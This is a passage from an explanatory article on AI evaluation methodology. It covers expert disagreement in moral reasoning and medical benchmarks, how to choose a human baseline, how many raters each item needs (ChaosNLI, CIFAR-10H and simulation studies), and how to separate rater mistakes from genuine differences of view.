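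Some philosophers object to moral deference even when the expert is right. A person who gives up meat only because an ethicist called it wrong has not understood why it is wrong. This objection matters more for a model that gives advice than for an answer key, which needs to be accurate whether or not its makers understand why its answers are right. A user who receives only a verdict from the model does not learn the reasons for it.

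The choice between experts and laypeople also depends on metaethics. For a relativist, an ethicist can at most interpret a society's standard well. A realist has more reason to listen to ethicists, but only if their training brings them closer to the truth.

On balance, these arguments support giving more weight to ethicists' judgments about the quality of moral reasoning than to their final verdicts. An evaluator could ask ethicists which considerations a good answer must address without letting them decide what everyone should conclude.

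### MoReBench and its critics

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) roughly follows this principle. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A typical criterion is that the response lists the people affected. An LLM then judges which criteria a model's response meets.

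Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts, 64% of whom had a doctorate. Nearly three quarters were men, and 72% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. A second expert reviewed and could edit each set of criteria. This review reduces the influence of any one person, but the resulting list doesn't show where the two experts disagreed.

Experts were asked to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, to check that the criteria did not favour a particular verdict. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Since even the experts' arguments scored well below the maximum, a model that misses many criteria may still reason as well as an expert.

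The models' reasoning met 72% to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 27% to 65% of those about logically weighing considerations. Chiu and colleagues conclude that progress on mathematics and code has not fully carried over to moral reasoning. But for models such as Gemini, they could grade only a generated summary of the model's thinking, which may leave steps out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the weakest models when graded on these summaries, but it ranked first of 13 when Zhu and Lazar rescored the models' answers under the same criteria.

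Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underestimates models because it never gives them the experts' task, which was to write criteria. When they gave models that task on a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the experts' content, while its ordinary answers scored 71%. This shows that a model can list a consideration when asked for criteria and still leave it out of an answer. But Mistral 7B, a far smaller and older model, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. The test therefore probably measures the ability to list familiar considerations rather than skill in weighing them.

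Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the instructions, which required each criterion to be something that most good responses would include. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the originals were needlessly demanding, for instance because they combined two requirements.

However, GPT-5.4 decided which criteria were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its changes. A language model might judge a qualification unnecessary when the philosopher thought it important. Even Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89 under the new criteria, so those criteria barely separate strong models from weak ones. Independent philosophers could better judge which changes were corrections and which made the test too easy.

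### Experts disagree in medicine too

Doctors often label cases without being certain of the diagnosis, even though a patient either has a disease or doesn't. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for skin conditions. A dermatologist who is unsure may give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible conditions, and another dermatologist may give a different list. The usual evaluation reduces these lists to one label and treats it as certain.

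Stutz and colleagues instead use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is and how uncertain those probabilities are. They draw many plausible versions of the answer, score the AI system against each and average the results. If eczema is the leading diagnosis in 70% of these versions and psoriasis in the other 30%, a system that answers "eczema" scores 70% for that case, rather than the 100% it would get under the usual method. They found that ignoring the uncertainty made AI systems look better than they were.

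Disagreement also affects the human score. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, grouped cases by how much a panel of three dermatologists agreed, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three suggestions. The table shows the results for one of their two datasets.

| Panel's agreement | AI accuracy | Dermatologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
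| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| All disagreed | 63% | 62% |

The AI matched the dermatologists only on cases where their colleagues could not agree. A test made up mostly of such cases would make the AI look as good as a dermatologist, even though it did clearly worse on the cases with the most reliable labels. In the other dataset, the dermatologists did better than the AI at all three levels of agreement.

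Replacing one expert with another can also change the labels. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists marked visible signs of a common skin cancer in 204 images. Any two of the first three almost agreed on 74% to 78% of the images, but the fourth almost agreed with each of them on only 47% to 52%. The fourth may have been careless or unusually observant, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

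Not all disagreement comes from unusual individuals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether AI replies to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, much of their agreement would be expected by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance was low, at a little under 0.4.

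Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, but the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or used ambiguous wording. These fixable problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Better questions would help somewhat, but evaluators should still expect qualified doctors to disagree.

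### Average expert, majority or best attempt

Whether AI "matches experts" depends on which experts it is compared with. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of melanoma diagnosis and found that AI performed about as well as dermatologists, though many of the studies had a risk of bias. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians in which an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists. These results are compatible if the most experienced specialists are better than the dermatologists in a typical study.

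Even with the same experts, the standard a model must meet depends on how evaluators summarise the experts' results. Suppose three radiologists each diagnose 80% of scans correctly and make their mistakes independently, while a model diagnoses 85% correctly.

| Human bar | Calculation | Score | Does the model beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | each radiologist's accuracy | 80% | Yes |
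| Majority of the three | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 90% | No |
| Best attempt on each scan | 1 − 0.2³ | 99% | No |

The average radiologist's score is a suitable bar for a claim that the model could do the work of a typical radiologist. The majority vote is a better bar if the model would replace a panel. The best attempt on each scan shows what the group could achieve if someone always knew which member to believe, but no hospital has that knowledge. The best attempt is a more sensible bar in fields where people can try several solutions and keep the one that works.

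The majority's advantage disappears if the experts make the same mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested dermatologists on images that AI models had misclassified. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.275, compared with 0.456 on a control set, and the dermatologists identified none of the basal cell carcinomas among the difficult images, so a vote would have missed them too. Doctors can also discuss a case until they reach a consensus, as some did in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018). Its evaluation uses the agreed grade as the best one available and measures how often the combined individual grades differ from it.

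When evaluators use the best attempt, the number of attempts also matters. If *n* people from the same population try a task once each, the best of them will on average stand at this point in the population's range of results:

expected percentile of the best attempt = *n* / (*n* + 1)

The best of two is at the 67th percentile on average, the best of three at the 75th and the best of ten at the 91st, so a benchmark can become harder to beat just because its makers recruited more people. Kilov and colleagues may have given laypeople an advantage in this way. If the researchers always recognised the best response, the same formula would put the best of five lay responses at about the 83rd percentile of lay responses, and the best of three philosophers' responses at the 75th percentile of philosophers' responses.

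*TasteVal*, the test of research judgement described earlier, had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task. Its bar is the best expert's score on each task, which is roughly the 75th percentile of the experts it could have recruited. The models did not get the same advantage, because their scores average six runs per task instead of taking the best.

The main measure in *TasteVal* is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempts. It would presumably beat the average expert by more.

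The choice of bar matters more for Opus 4.8. Its score of 0.84 is slightly below the bar set by human experts, but the model may well have done better than a typical expert. *TasteVal* reports a large spread in human performance but no score for the average expert, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 people the model outperformed.

Publishing each expert's result would let readers calculate whichever summary fits their question. The makers of SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs, had three dermatologists review many of the cases but released the diagnoses as one list per case, without recording who gave which. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists on only 78 of its 318 suitable cases. Those 78 were harder than the rest, with more suggested diagnoses and less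 confident dermatologists, so both the models and the dermatologists would probably have scored higher on the full set.

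## Collecting enough judgements per item

After choosing a reference population, researchers have to decide how many of its members should judge each item. A panel of the usual three to five raters often gets the majority's view wrong. Suppose 60% of the news site's subscribers would find a comment offensive, and researchers ask five subscribers at random. The panel's majority will call the comment harmless if two or fewer of the five find it offensive:

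chance of a wrong majority = 0.4⁵ + (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴) + (10 × 0.6² × 0.4³) ≈ 32%

The soft label is imprecise too. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the panel's share and the population's, is:

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) / number of raters)

This comes to 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. The table uses odd numbers of raters to avoid ties.

| Raters per item | Wrong majority when 60% agree | Wrong majority when 80% agree | Standard error when 60% agree |
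|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 0.22 |
| 25 | 15% | under 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 101 | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.05 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. Adding raters quickly reveals the majority view when 80% of people agree, but it helps much less when opinion is nearly even. If 55% of people find a comment offensive, most members of a 101-person panel will still judge it inoffensive 16% of the time.

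Close splits can be common. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study of chatbot safety ratings, around a quarter of the conversations got between 15 and 25 votes on each side. Even a unanimous panel of three can mislead on such items, because three raters will all give the same answer 28% of the time when the population is split 60–40.

### ChaosNLI: a hundred raters per item

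For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing benchmarks. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers natural language inference, the task of working out what follows from a text. In SNLI and MNLI, a rater reads a context and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third benchmark, αNLI, the rater picks which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

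| Benchmark | Items | Original labels per item | Items whose majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |

The rates for SNLI and MNLI are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose only items on which the original raters had split three to two. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one, each of which has about 10,000 items. These are minimum figures because the other items kept their old labels. The 10.6% for αNLI covers the whole development set. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses ChaosNLI to test how well models match the spread of human answers. It describes the items as chosen for their ambiguity, which is true only of those from SNLI and MNLI.

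The new raters split evenly on some items. One context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Fifty raters accepted the statement that the person is falling to safety, and fifty chose "neither". On other items, most new raters disagreed with the original majority. Three of the five original raters had agreed that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither".

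Chance would rarely produce that reversal. If only 7% of people accept a statement, three or more of five raters will accept it about 0.3% of the time. Such flukes still occur among 10,000 items, and Nie and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a changed label. The new raters also had different instructions and had to pass tests, so some labels may have changed for reasons other than the number of raters.

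Nie and colleagues tested raters on items where more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 had given the same answer. They needed these tests because the usual check, whether raters agree with one another, would have penalised the disagreement that the dataset was meant to record. Raters had to get five easy items right before starting and then score at least 75% in a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% of applicants failed the first test, and the researchers later blocked 14.1% of workers for poor results. Raters who missed a check item saw the expected answer, which may have led them to interpret the task more similarly.

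A separate panel of 100 people then labelled 200 items from each benchmark. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the two panels' soft labels was 0.04 for αNLI, 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Two random samples of 100 people from the same population would typically be about 0.04 apart on a question with two answers and 0.06 apart on one with three, so the soft labels were about as repeatable as panels of this size allow. The majority label was less repeatable, as the panels agreed on it for 97% of αNLI items and 94% of SNLI items, but only 86% of MNLI items.

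### CIFAR-10H: fifty raters per image

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of its 10,000 test images, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63. They called the dataset CIFAR-10H.

Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 images. An obvious image appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. They chose the images partly for their low resolution (32 by 32 pixels), because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects. Even so, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty.

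The spread contained useful information that the gold labels lacked. Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on either the soft labels or the gold labels, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object, such as zebras, which should be classified as horses. Accuracy was 51.4% with soft labels and 49.4% with gold labels. The researchers also trained classifiers using the same averaged soft label for every image in a category, so that every cat was labelled as equally dog-like. These classifiers predicted people's answers less well than those trained on each image's own soft label, so people's doubts depended on the particular image.

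Since the disagreement is concentrated in a minority of images, a project could save money by starting with five raters per item and adding more only where the five disagree. Peterson and colleagues suggest concentrating on the more informative images in this way. However, this approach would miss some contested items. If 20% of people dissent on an item, all five raters will still give the majority's answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five raters had been unanimous. The new labels still showed some disagreement, with an average entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees) of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

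### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between asking about more items and asking more people about each item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals. The better choice depends on what the researchers want to measure.

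For finding out which of two models matches the gold labels more often, labelling more items is usually better than collecting more labels per item. Small panels often get the majority wrong, but wrong labels lower both models' scores, and a large number of items can make up for them. Suppose every comment splits subscribers 60–40. Model A always gives the majority's answer, and model B gives the minority's answer on a tenth of the comments. The researchers can afford 5,000 labels.

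| Design | Model A's score | Model B's score | Gap | 95% margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comments, one rater each | 60.0% | 58.0% | 2.0 points | ±0.9 |
| 1,000 comments, five raters each | 68.3% | 64.6% | 3.7 points | ±1.9 |

Using five raters per comment widens the gap between A and B, but the margin of error grows faster. One rater per comment therefore gives stronger evidence that A is ahead, even though 40% of its gold labels contradict the majority of subscribers. Both designs badly underestimate how often the models agree with that majority, which is 100% of the time for A and 90% for B.

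An evaluation needs more raters when a model has to predict the share of people who give each answer. Suppose 60% of subscribers find a comment offensive, model A predicts 60% and model B predicts 70%. With five raters, A's prediction will differ from the share recorded among them by 17 percentage points on average, and B's by 20. With a hundred raters, the average differences are 4 and 10 points. Asking panels of five about thousands of similar comments would still leave A's average error at about 17 points, because the error comes from the size of each panel.

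### What the simulations recommend

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated human ratings that resembled existing datasets, a good model whose answers followed the same pattern, and a worse model whose answers were slightly distorted. They then checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two models apart.

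Five to ten raters per item were too few for many measures. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's rating and the human average. Counting the items on which each model came closer to the human average worked better with more items and fewer raters. However, the datasets had too few ratings per item to show how opinions on a single item are distributed, so Homan and colleagues had to assume the shape of that distribution.

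*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget needed to detect a fairly large difference between two models, where 30% of the worse model's answer pattern was noise. Brackets show the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Labels needed to compare majority answers | Labels needed to compare the spread of answers |
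|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 rater per item) | 1,000 (120 raters per item) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code, offensive content rated in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

Korn and Welty, who worked on both studies, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That is good advice for measuring the range of opinion. For majority answers, one or two raters mostly worked best in the same simulations, though in one case 100 did.

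The small budgets in the right-hand column also need caution. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, too few to judge a toxicity classifier. So few items suffice in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model may do well on most comments but fail on sarcasm or on insults in a particular dialect, and a benchmark can detect such failures only if it contains enough of those comments.

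#### Raters who judge many items

Both simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, which overstates the evidence when each person rates many items, as in POPQUORN. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this dependence by repeatedly resampling real ratings, with new raters for every item in one version and the same raters across items in the other.

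On DICES, keeping the same raters raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, whether the score was mean absolute error or Jensen–Shannon distance. These figures are approximate because the study tested in steps of 20, and the best number could be higher than 100, the most it tried. When the models differed less, the best number for mean absolute error rose only from 80 to 100. For accuracy, 40 raters worked best whether or not the raters stayed the same, although *Forest vs Tree* had found one rater best on the same dataset. The recommended number evidently depends a lot on how researchers simulate the raters and models.

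The finding that researchers need more labels overall is more robust. In the toxic comments dataset, the same people rated all the comments in a batch of 20. When the metric was accuracy, accounting for these batches raised the required budget from 500 labels to 2,500, while the best number of raters per item stayed at one. When it was mean absolute error, the budget doubled from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

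### Why a translation study favoured more items

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) instead recommended using one rater per item and as many items as possible. They asked professional translators to mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

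One paper measured how often repeating a study would preserve its findings. A repeat counted as a success only if every system that was significantly better than another in the first study was also ahead of that other system in the second. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

This fits the other results, because Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average quality. If the ratings are independent, the uncertainty in an average score has two parts:

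variance of the average = (variance between items / items) + (variance between raters on the same item / total ratings)

With a fixed budget, the total number of ratings is the same however researchers divide them among items. The error from rater disagreement depends on that total, so it does not change, while the error from sampling items shrinks as the number of items grows. One rater per item is therefore best for estimating an average, however much raters disagree. But comparing whole distributions requires enough raters per item to make each item's soft label accurate.

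The independence assumption fails if a strict rater sees more of one system's output than another's. Riley and colleagues addressed this by giving every system's translation of a document to the same rater, so that the rater's strictness affected all the systems alike. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations freely.

The translators also had training and a detailed scheme for classifying errors, although some still rated errors as minor that others rated as major. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may apply less well to non-experts. They compared only one rating with two, so their experiment doesn't show whether 50 raters would be useful for other purposes. Even for translation, earlier work they cite needed at least 15 crowdworker ratings per item to score individual segments accurately.

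Researchers who want both a reliable ranking and accurate soft labels could collect one label for each of many items and send a random subset to a large panel. They need a random subset to estimate how much people disagree across the whole benchmark. ChaosNLI selected items with three-to-two label splits, which is useful for studying disagreement but would greatly exaggerate how common it is.

### How instructions create or suppress disagreement

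The number of raters needed also depends on what the researchers ask them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches and illustrates them with an experiment on labelling hate speech. Descriptive guidelines encourage raters to give their own views, and the resulting labels can be used to survey what people believe. Prescriptive guidelines tell raters to apply one view consistently, which is useful for training a model to enforce a policy.

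The news site could ask its raters a descriptive question, such as "Do you find this comment offensive?" A prescriptive question would ask whether the comment breaks a rule against insulting people for their religion, and would include examples of what counts. A rater who finds a joke about priests harmless could still agree that it breaks the rule.

Clear rules can greatly reduce the number of raters needed. Suppose 60% of raters find a comment offensive but 95% agree that it breaks a site's rule. With five raters, the chance of a wrong majority is 32% if they judge whether the comment is offensive, but about 0.1% if they judge whether it breaks the rule. The site's subscribers still disagree as much as before about whether the comment is offensive. The site has chosen the label by writing the rule, and another site with a different rule could get equally high agreement on the opposite label.

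A low agreement coefficient suggests that the rule is unclear or the raters are careless if the guidelines are prescriptive. Under descriptive guidelines, it may only mean that people's views differ, and adding rules until the coefficient rises would remove the information the researchers wanted to collect.

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset makers should explicitly choose whether labels will follow a consistent policy or record raters' opinions. They say makers have often acknowledged that raters are subjective without managing it, which produces partly subjective datasets that serve neither purpose well. Raters who get a vague definition of "toxic" will fill the gaps with their own opinions, so their labels are neither consistent with one policy nor a clean survey of opinion.

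The choice isn't always clear-cut. Nie and colleagues wanted a description of how people draw inferences, but they defined the three answers for their raters and corrected those who missed check items. Some guidance is unavoidable, because raters who understand the question differently will give different answers even if they hold the same views. Dataset makers should publish the exact instructions along with the labels, so users can tell which question the raters were answering.

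## Separating mistakes from ambiguity and real differences of view

Suppose nine of ten raters call a comment harmless and the tenth calls it offensive. The tenth may have clicked the wrong button, missed a joke, read "offensive" more broadly than the others, found both answers reasonable, or objected to an insult that the others don't mind. The dataset records the same label in every case. Researchers should discard that label if it was a wrong click and keep it if it was an objection, so they need to know something about how the rater arrived at it.

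### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into the item, the task and the rater. The table divides them a little further by the evidence that would indicate each.

| Cause | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater clicks the wrong button | The rater gives a different answer later and disowns the first one |
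| Unclear item | "Oh, that's just perfect", with no context | Raters agree more once they see the rest of the conversation |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't say who must find the comment offensive | Raters agree more once the guidelines say so |
| Several acceptable answers | A joke that is both affectionate and rude | Raters choose both answers when the form allows it |
| Different values | Raters disagree about whether mocking a religion is offensive | Raters understand the comment and the question alike, keep their answers and reject the other side's reasons |

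The test for unclear instructions is easy to misuse, because prescriptive guidelines also produce agreement among raters whose values differ. A fair test clarifies the question without telling raters how to answer it, for example by explaining that "offensive" means offensive to the rater personally.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" lacks a clear definition. More context helps with ambiguity, and a better definition helps with vagueness. But Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear for one question and ambiguous for another. Raters may all agree that a comment mentions priests and still disagree about whether it mocks them.

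Most datasets can't separate mistakes from ambiguity and real differences of view, because each rater labels each item only once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a second round of labeling helps. It treats a label as a measurement that depends on the answer most people would give, the rater's interpretation of the item, the item's difficulty, and the rater's lasting habits and momentary lapses.

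In one of their invented examples, two raters check twice the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, which suggests a lasting difference between them, such as in medical knowledge. In another, both raters correctly answer "true" in the first round to the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but one answers "false" in the second, which looks like a lapse. A researcher with only the second round would see one "true" and one "false" in each example.

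A rater can give the same label consistently even when it doesn't express their view. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive may miss it every time in "Whatever you say, boss" and label the remark inoffensive. To distinguish this rater from one who finds the remark harmless, researchers have to ask both to review their own labels.

### More ratings, more context and a test for clusters

Before asking people to explain their answers, researchers can check whether the disagreement goes away with more data. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, did this for natural language inference, the task that ChaosNLI later covered. They collected about 50 ratings for each of nearly 500 items. The disagreement very often persisted as they added ratings and varied how much context raters saw, so it was not due to small panels, and missing context was not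 the main cause.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether the ratings of an item formed more than one cluster. This was possible because their raters gave a number instead of choosing a category. If everyone has the same answer in mind and misses it slightly, the numbers should form a single bell curve. If people hold two different answers, two overlapping curves should describe the numbers better. They found that a mixture of curves could describe people's ratings better than a single one.

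Extra curves always improve the fit to the ratings used to draw them, so a fair comparison uses ratings the researchers held back. Suppose half of the raters answer around 20 out of 100 and half around 80, with a standard deviation of 10 in each half. A single curve would centre on 50, where hardly anyone answered, with a standard deviation of about 32. Ten new ratings would typically be about 100 times as likely under the two-curve description as under the single curve.

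Two clusters of raters show that two answers are common, but not why. Chew and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they share a shortcut, such as accepting any statement that repeats many words from the context. Those raters would form a cluster without holding a distinct point of view.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty of the best inference models of the time did not reflect people's disagreements. A model's 60% confidence in an answer is not a prediction that 60% of people will give it.

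### VariErr: raters who review their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes more directly. Four raters, three of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 reasons in total. At least a month later, each rater read all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

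A label on an item counted as an error only if none of the raters who chose it approved their own reason for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Raters failed to approve 11.4% of their own reasons. Removing the labels they no longer supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the items still averaged 1.5 labels each. Mistakes therefore explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains.

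In one item that illustrates the definition, the context says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason | Raters' later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | The piece costs five dollars | All four rejected it, including its author |
| Neither | The context gives no maximum price (two raters) | All four approved both versions |
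| Definitely incorrect | The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Its author and one other rejected it, and two approved it |

"Definitely incorrect" counts as an error because its author withdrew it, although two of the other three raters thought the reason made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a standard that requires at least two of the three other raters to approve a reason. About 27% of the distinct labels fail that test. However, it partly brings back the majority vote, since a rater with an unusual but defensible reading could be outvoted by colleagues who don't share it.

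Relying on raters to identify their own errors also has problems. Raters saw everyone's reasons before reviewing their own, so some of the "errors" may be changes of mind after reading a better argument. A rater who misunderstands an item in the same way twice will approve the mistake. Raters also withdrew only 6% of their "neither" labels, compared with 16% of "definitely correct" and 18% of "definitely incorrect", perhaps because a cautious answer is hard to refute.

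The 14.7% is not an error rate for datasets in general, either, since ChaosNLI's MNLI items had already divided raters.

#### Rare labels are often not mistakes

Deleting labels that hardly anyone chose would be a simpler way to clean a dataset, but it can also remove labels that annotators still stand by. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked VariErr's labels by the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 raters. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, only 35 were errors according to the VariErr annotators who had assigned them. At least one annotator still stood by each of the other 65 after a month or more.

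Three trained raters who see the reasons for a label can evidently detect mistakes better than a hundred people who only vote. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious using approvals from the other three VariErr raters, 47 were errors. The figure for GPT-4, which also read the reasons, was 46.

#### Stable views or strict reviewers?

Chew and colleagues reanalysed VariErr to find out whether its raters were aiming at one shared answer or at answers of their own. They estimated how much the approval of a reason depended on four things:

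| Source of variation in approvals | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the reason | 1.16 |
| Which item it was about | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of author and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

They conclude that raters' individual answers describe the data better than a single shared truth does, but the figures don't support this very well. By their own criterion, if each rater had an individual truth, the variance for authors and for pairings should be much larger than the variance for items, whereas both are much smaller. The largest figure mainly reflects how strict each reviewer was in general, not what they thought of any particular sentence.

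The variance for pairings is better evidence of shared interpretations, because it means some raters found each other's reasons more convincing than their general strictness would predict. But four raters are too few to show much about people at large. Chew and colleagues describe the result as evidence towards real variation, not as proof.

Raters' strictness also affects the error count. In their model, a typical VariErr rater rejected about 7% of their own labels on review. A rater one standard deviation stricter would reject about 21%, and one a standard deviation more lenient about 2%. A project that defines errors by self-review therefore partly measures how willing its raters are to admit them.

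### Sentence structure explains very little

If some items are inherently confusing, researchers might hope to spot them from the text before paying for labels. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested one plausible feature on 3,113 ChaosNLI items.

The feature is which inferences a sentence allows. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, so replacing "dogs" with a more general word is safe. "No dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark. "Most dogs bark" implies neither that most animals bark nor that most puppies do. People who don't keep track of words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so raters might disagree.

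Choi used a program to find the 555 statements that contained such words. They attracted slightly more disagreement. If one of these statements and one ordinary statement were picked at random, the first would have the wider spread of answers about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the type of statement explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement between items. Adding similar features, for 20 in all, raised the figure to 5.0% on items not used to fit the statistical model. Choi hand-checked some of the program's output and concluded that its errors could account for most of even this small difference.

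The kinds of disagreement did not detectably differ either. Among VariErr items with more than one label, Choi found at least one erroneous label in 40% of those with such words and 33% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. Raters also gave similar types of reasons in both groups.

These results cover only items that had already divided raters, so sentence structure might explain more across a whole benchmark. But Chew and colleagues also found that sentence length and shared vocabulary barely predicted which VariErr labels would depart from the consensus. The odds of such a departure were about nine times as high for items they classed as ambiguous, but they identified those items from the labels themselves, so this finding can't help a researcher predict disagreement before collecting labels.

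### How forcing one answer distorts the record

The VariErr raters could give several labels, but most projects make raters choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what this does to tests of LLM judges. Their model of how a person produces a rating has three steps:

1. The rater finds one or more answers reasonable. These make up the rater's response set.
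2. The rater may make a mistake, so the set they have in mind can differ from the one they would settle on after careful thought.
3. The form accepts only one answer, so a rater with several in mind has to pick.

Suppose 100 subscribers read a sarcastic comment. Twenty think only "offensive" is reasonable, 40 think only "not offensive" is, and 40 would accept either. One in ten of those with a single reasonable answer mistakenly has the opposite one in mind. Those who would accept either choose "not offensive" three times out of four, perhaps because they don't like to accuse anyone.

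| Step | Only "offensive" | Only "not offensive" | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that subscribers find reasonable | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| After slips | 22 | 38 | 40 |
| Answers recorded | 32 | 68 | – |

The soft label is 0.32 for "offensive", although 60 of the 100 subscribers consider that answer reasonable. The slips changed the figure by only two points. The gap exists mostly because 30 people who would have accepted "offensive" had to leave it out.

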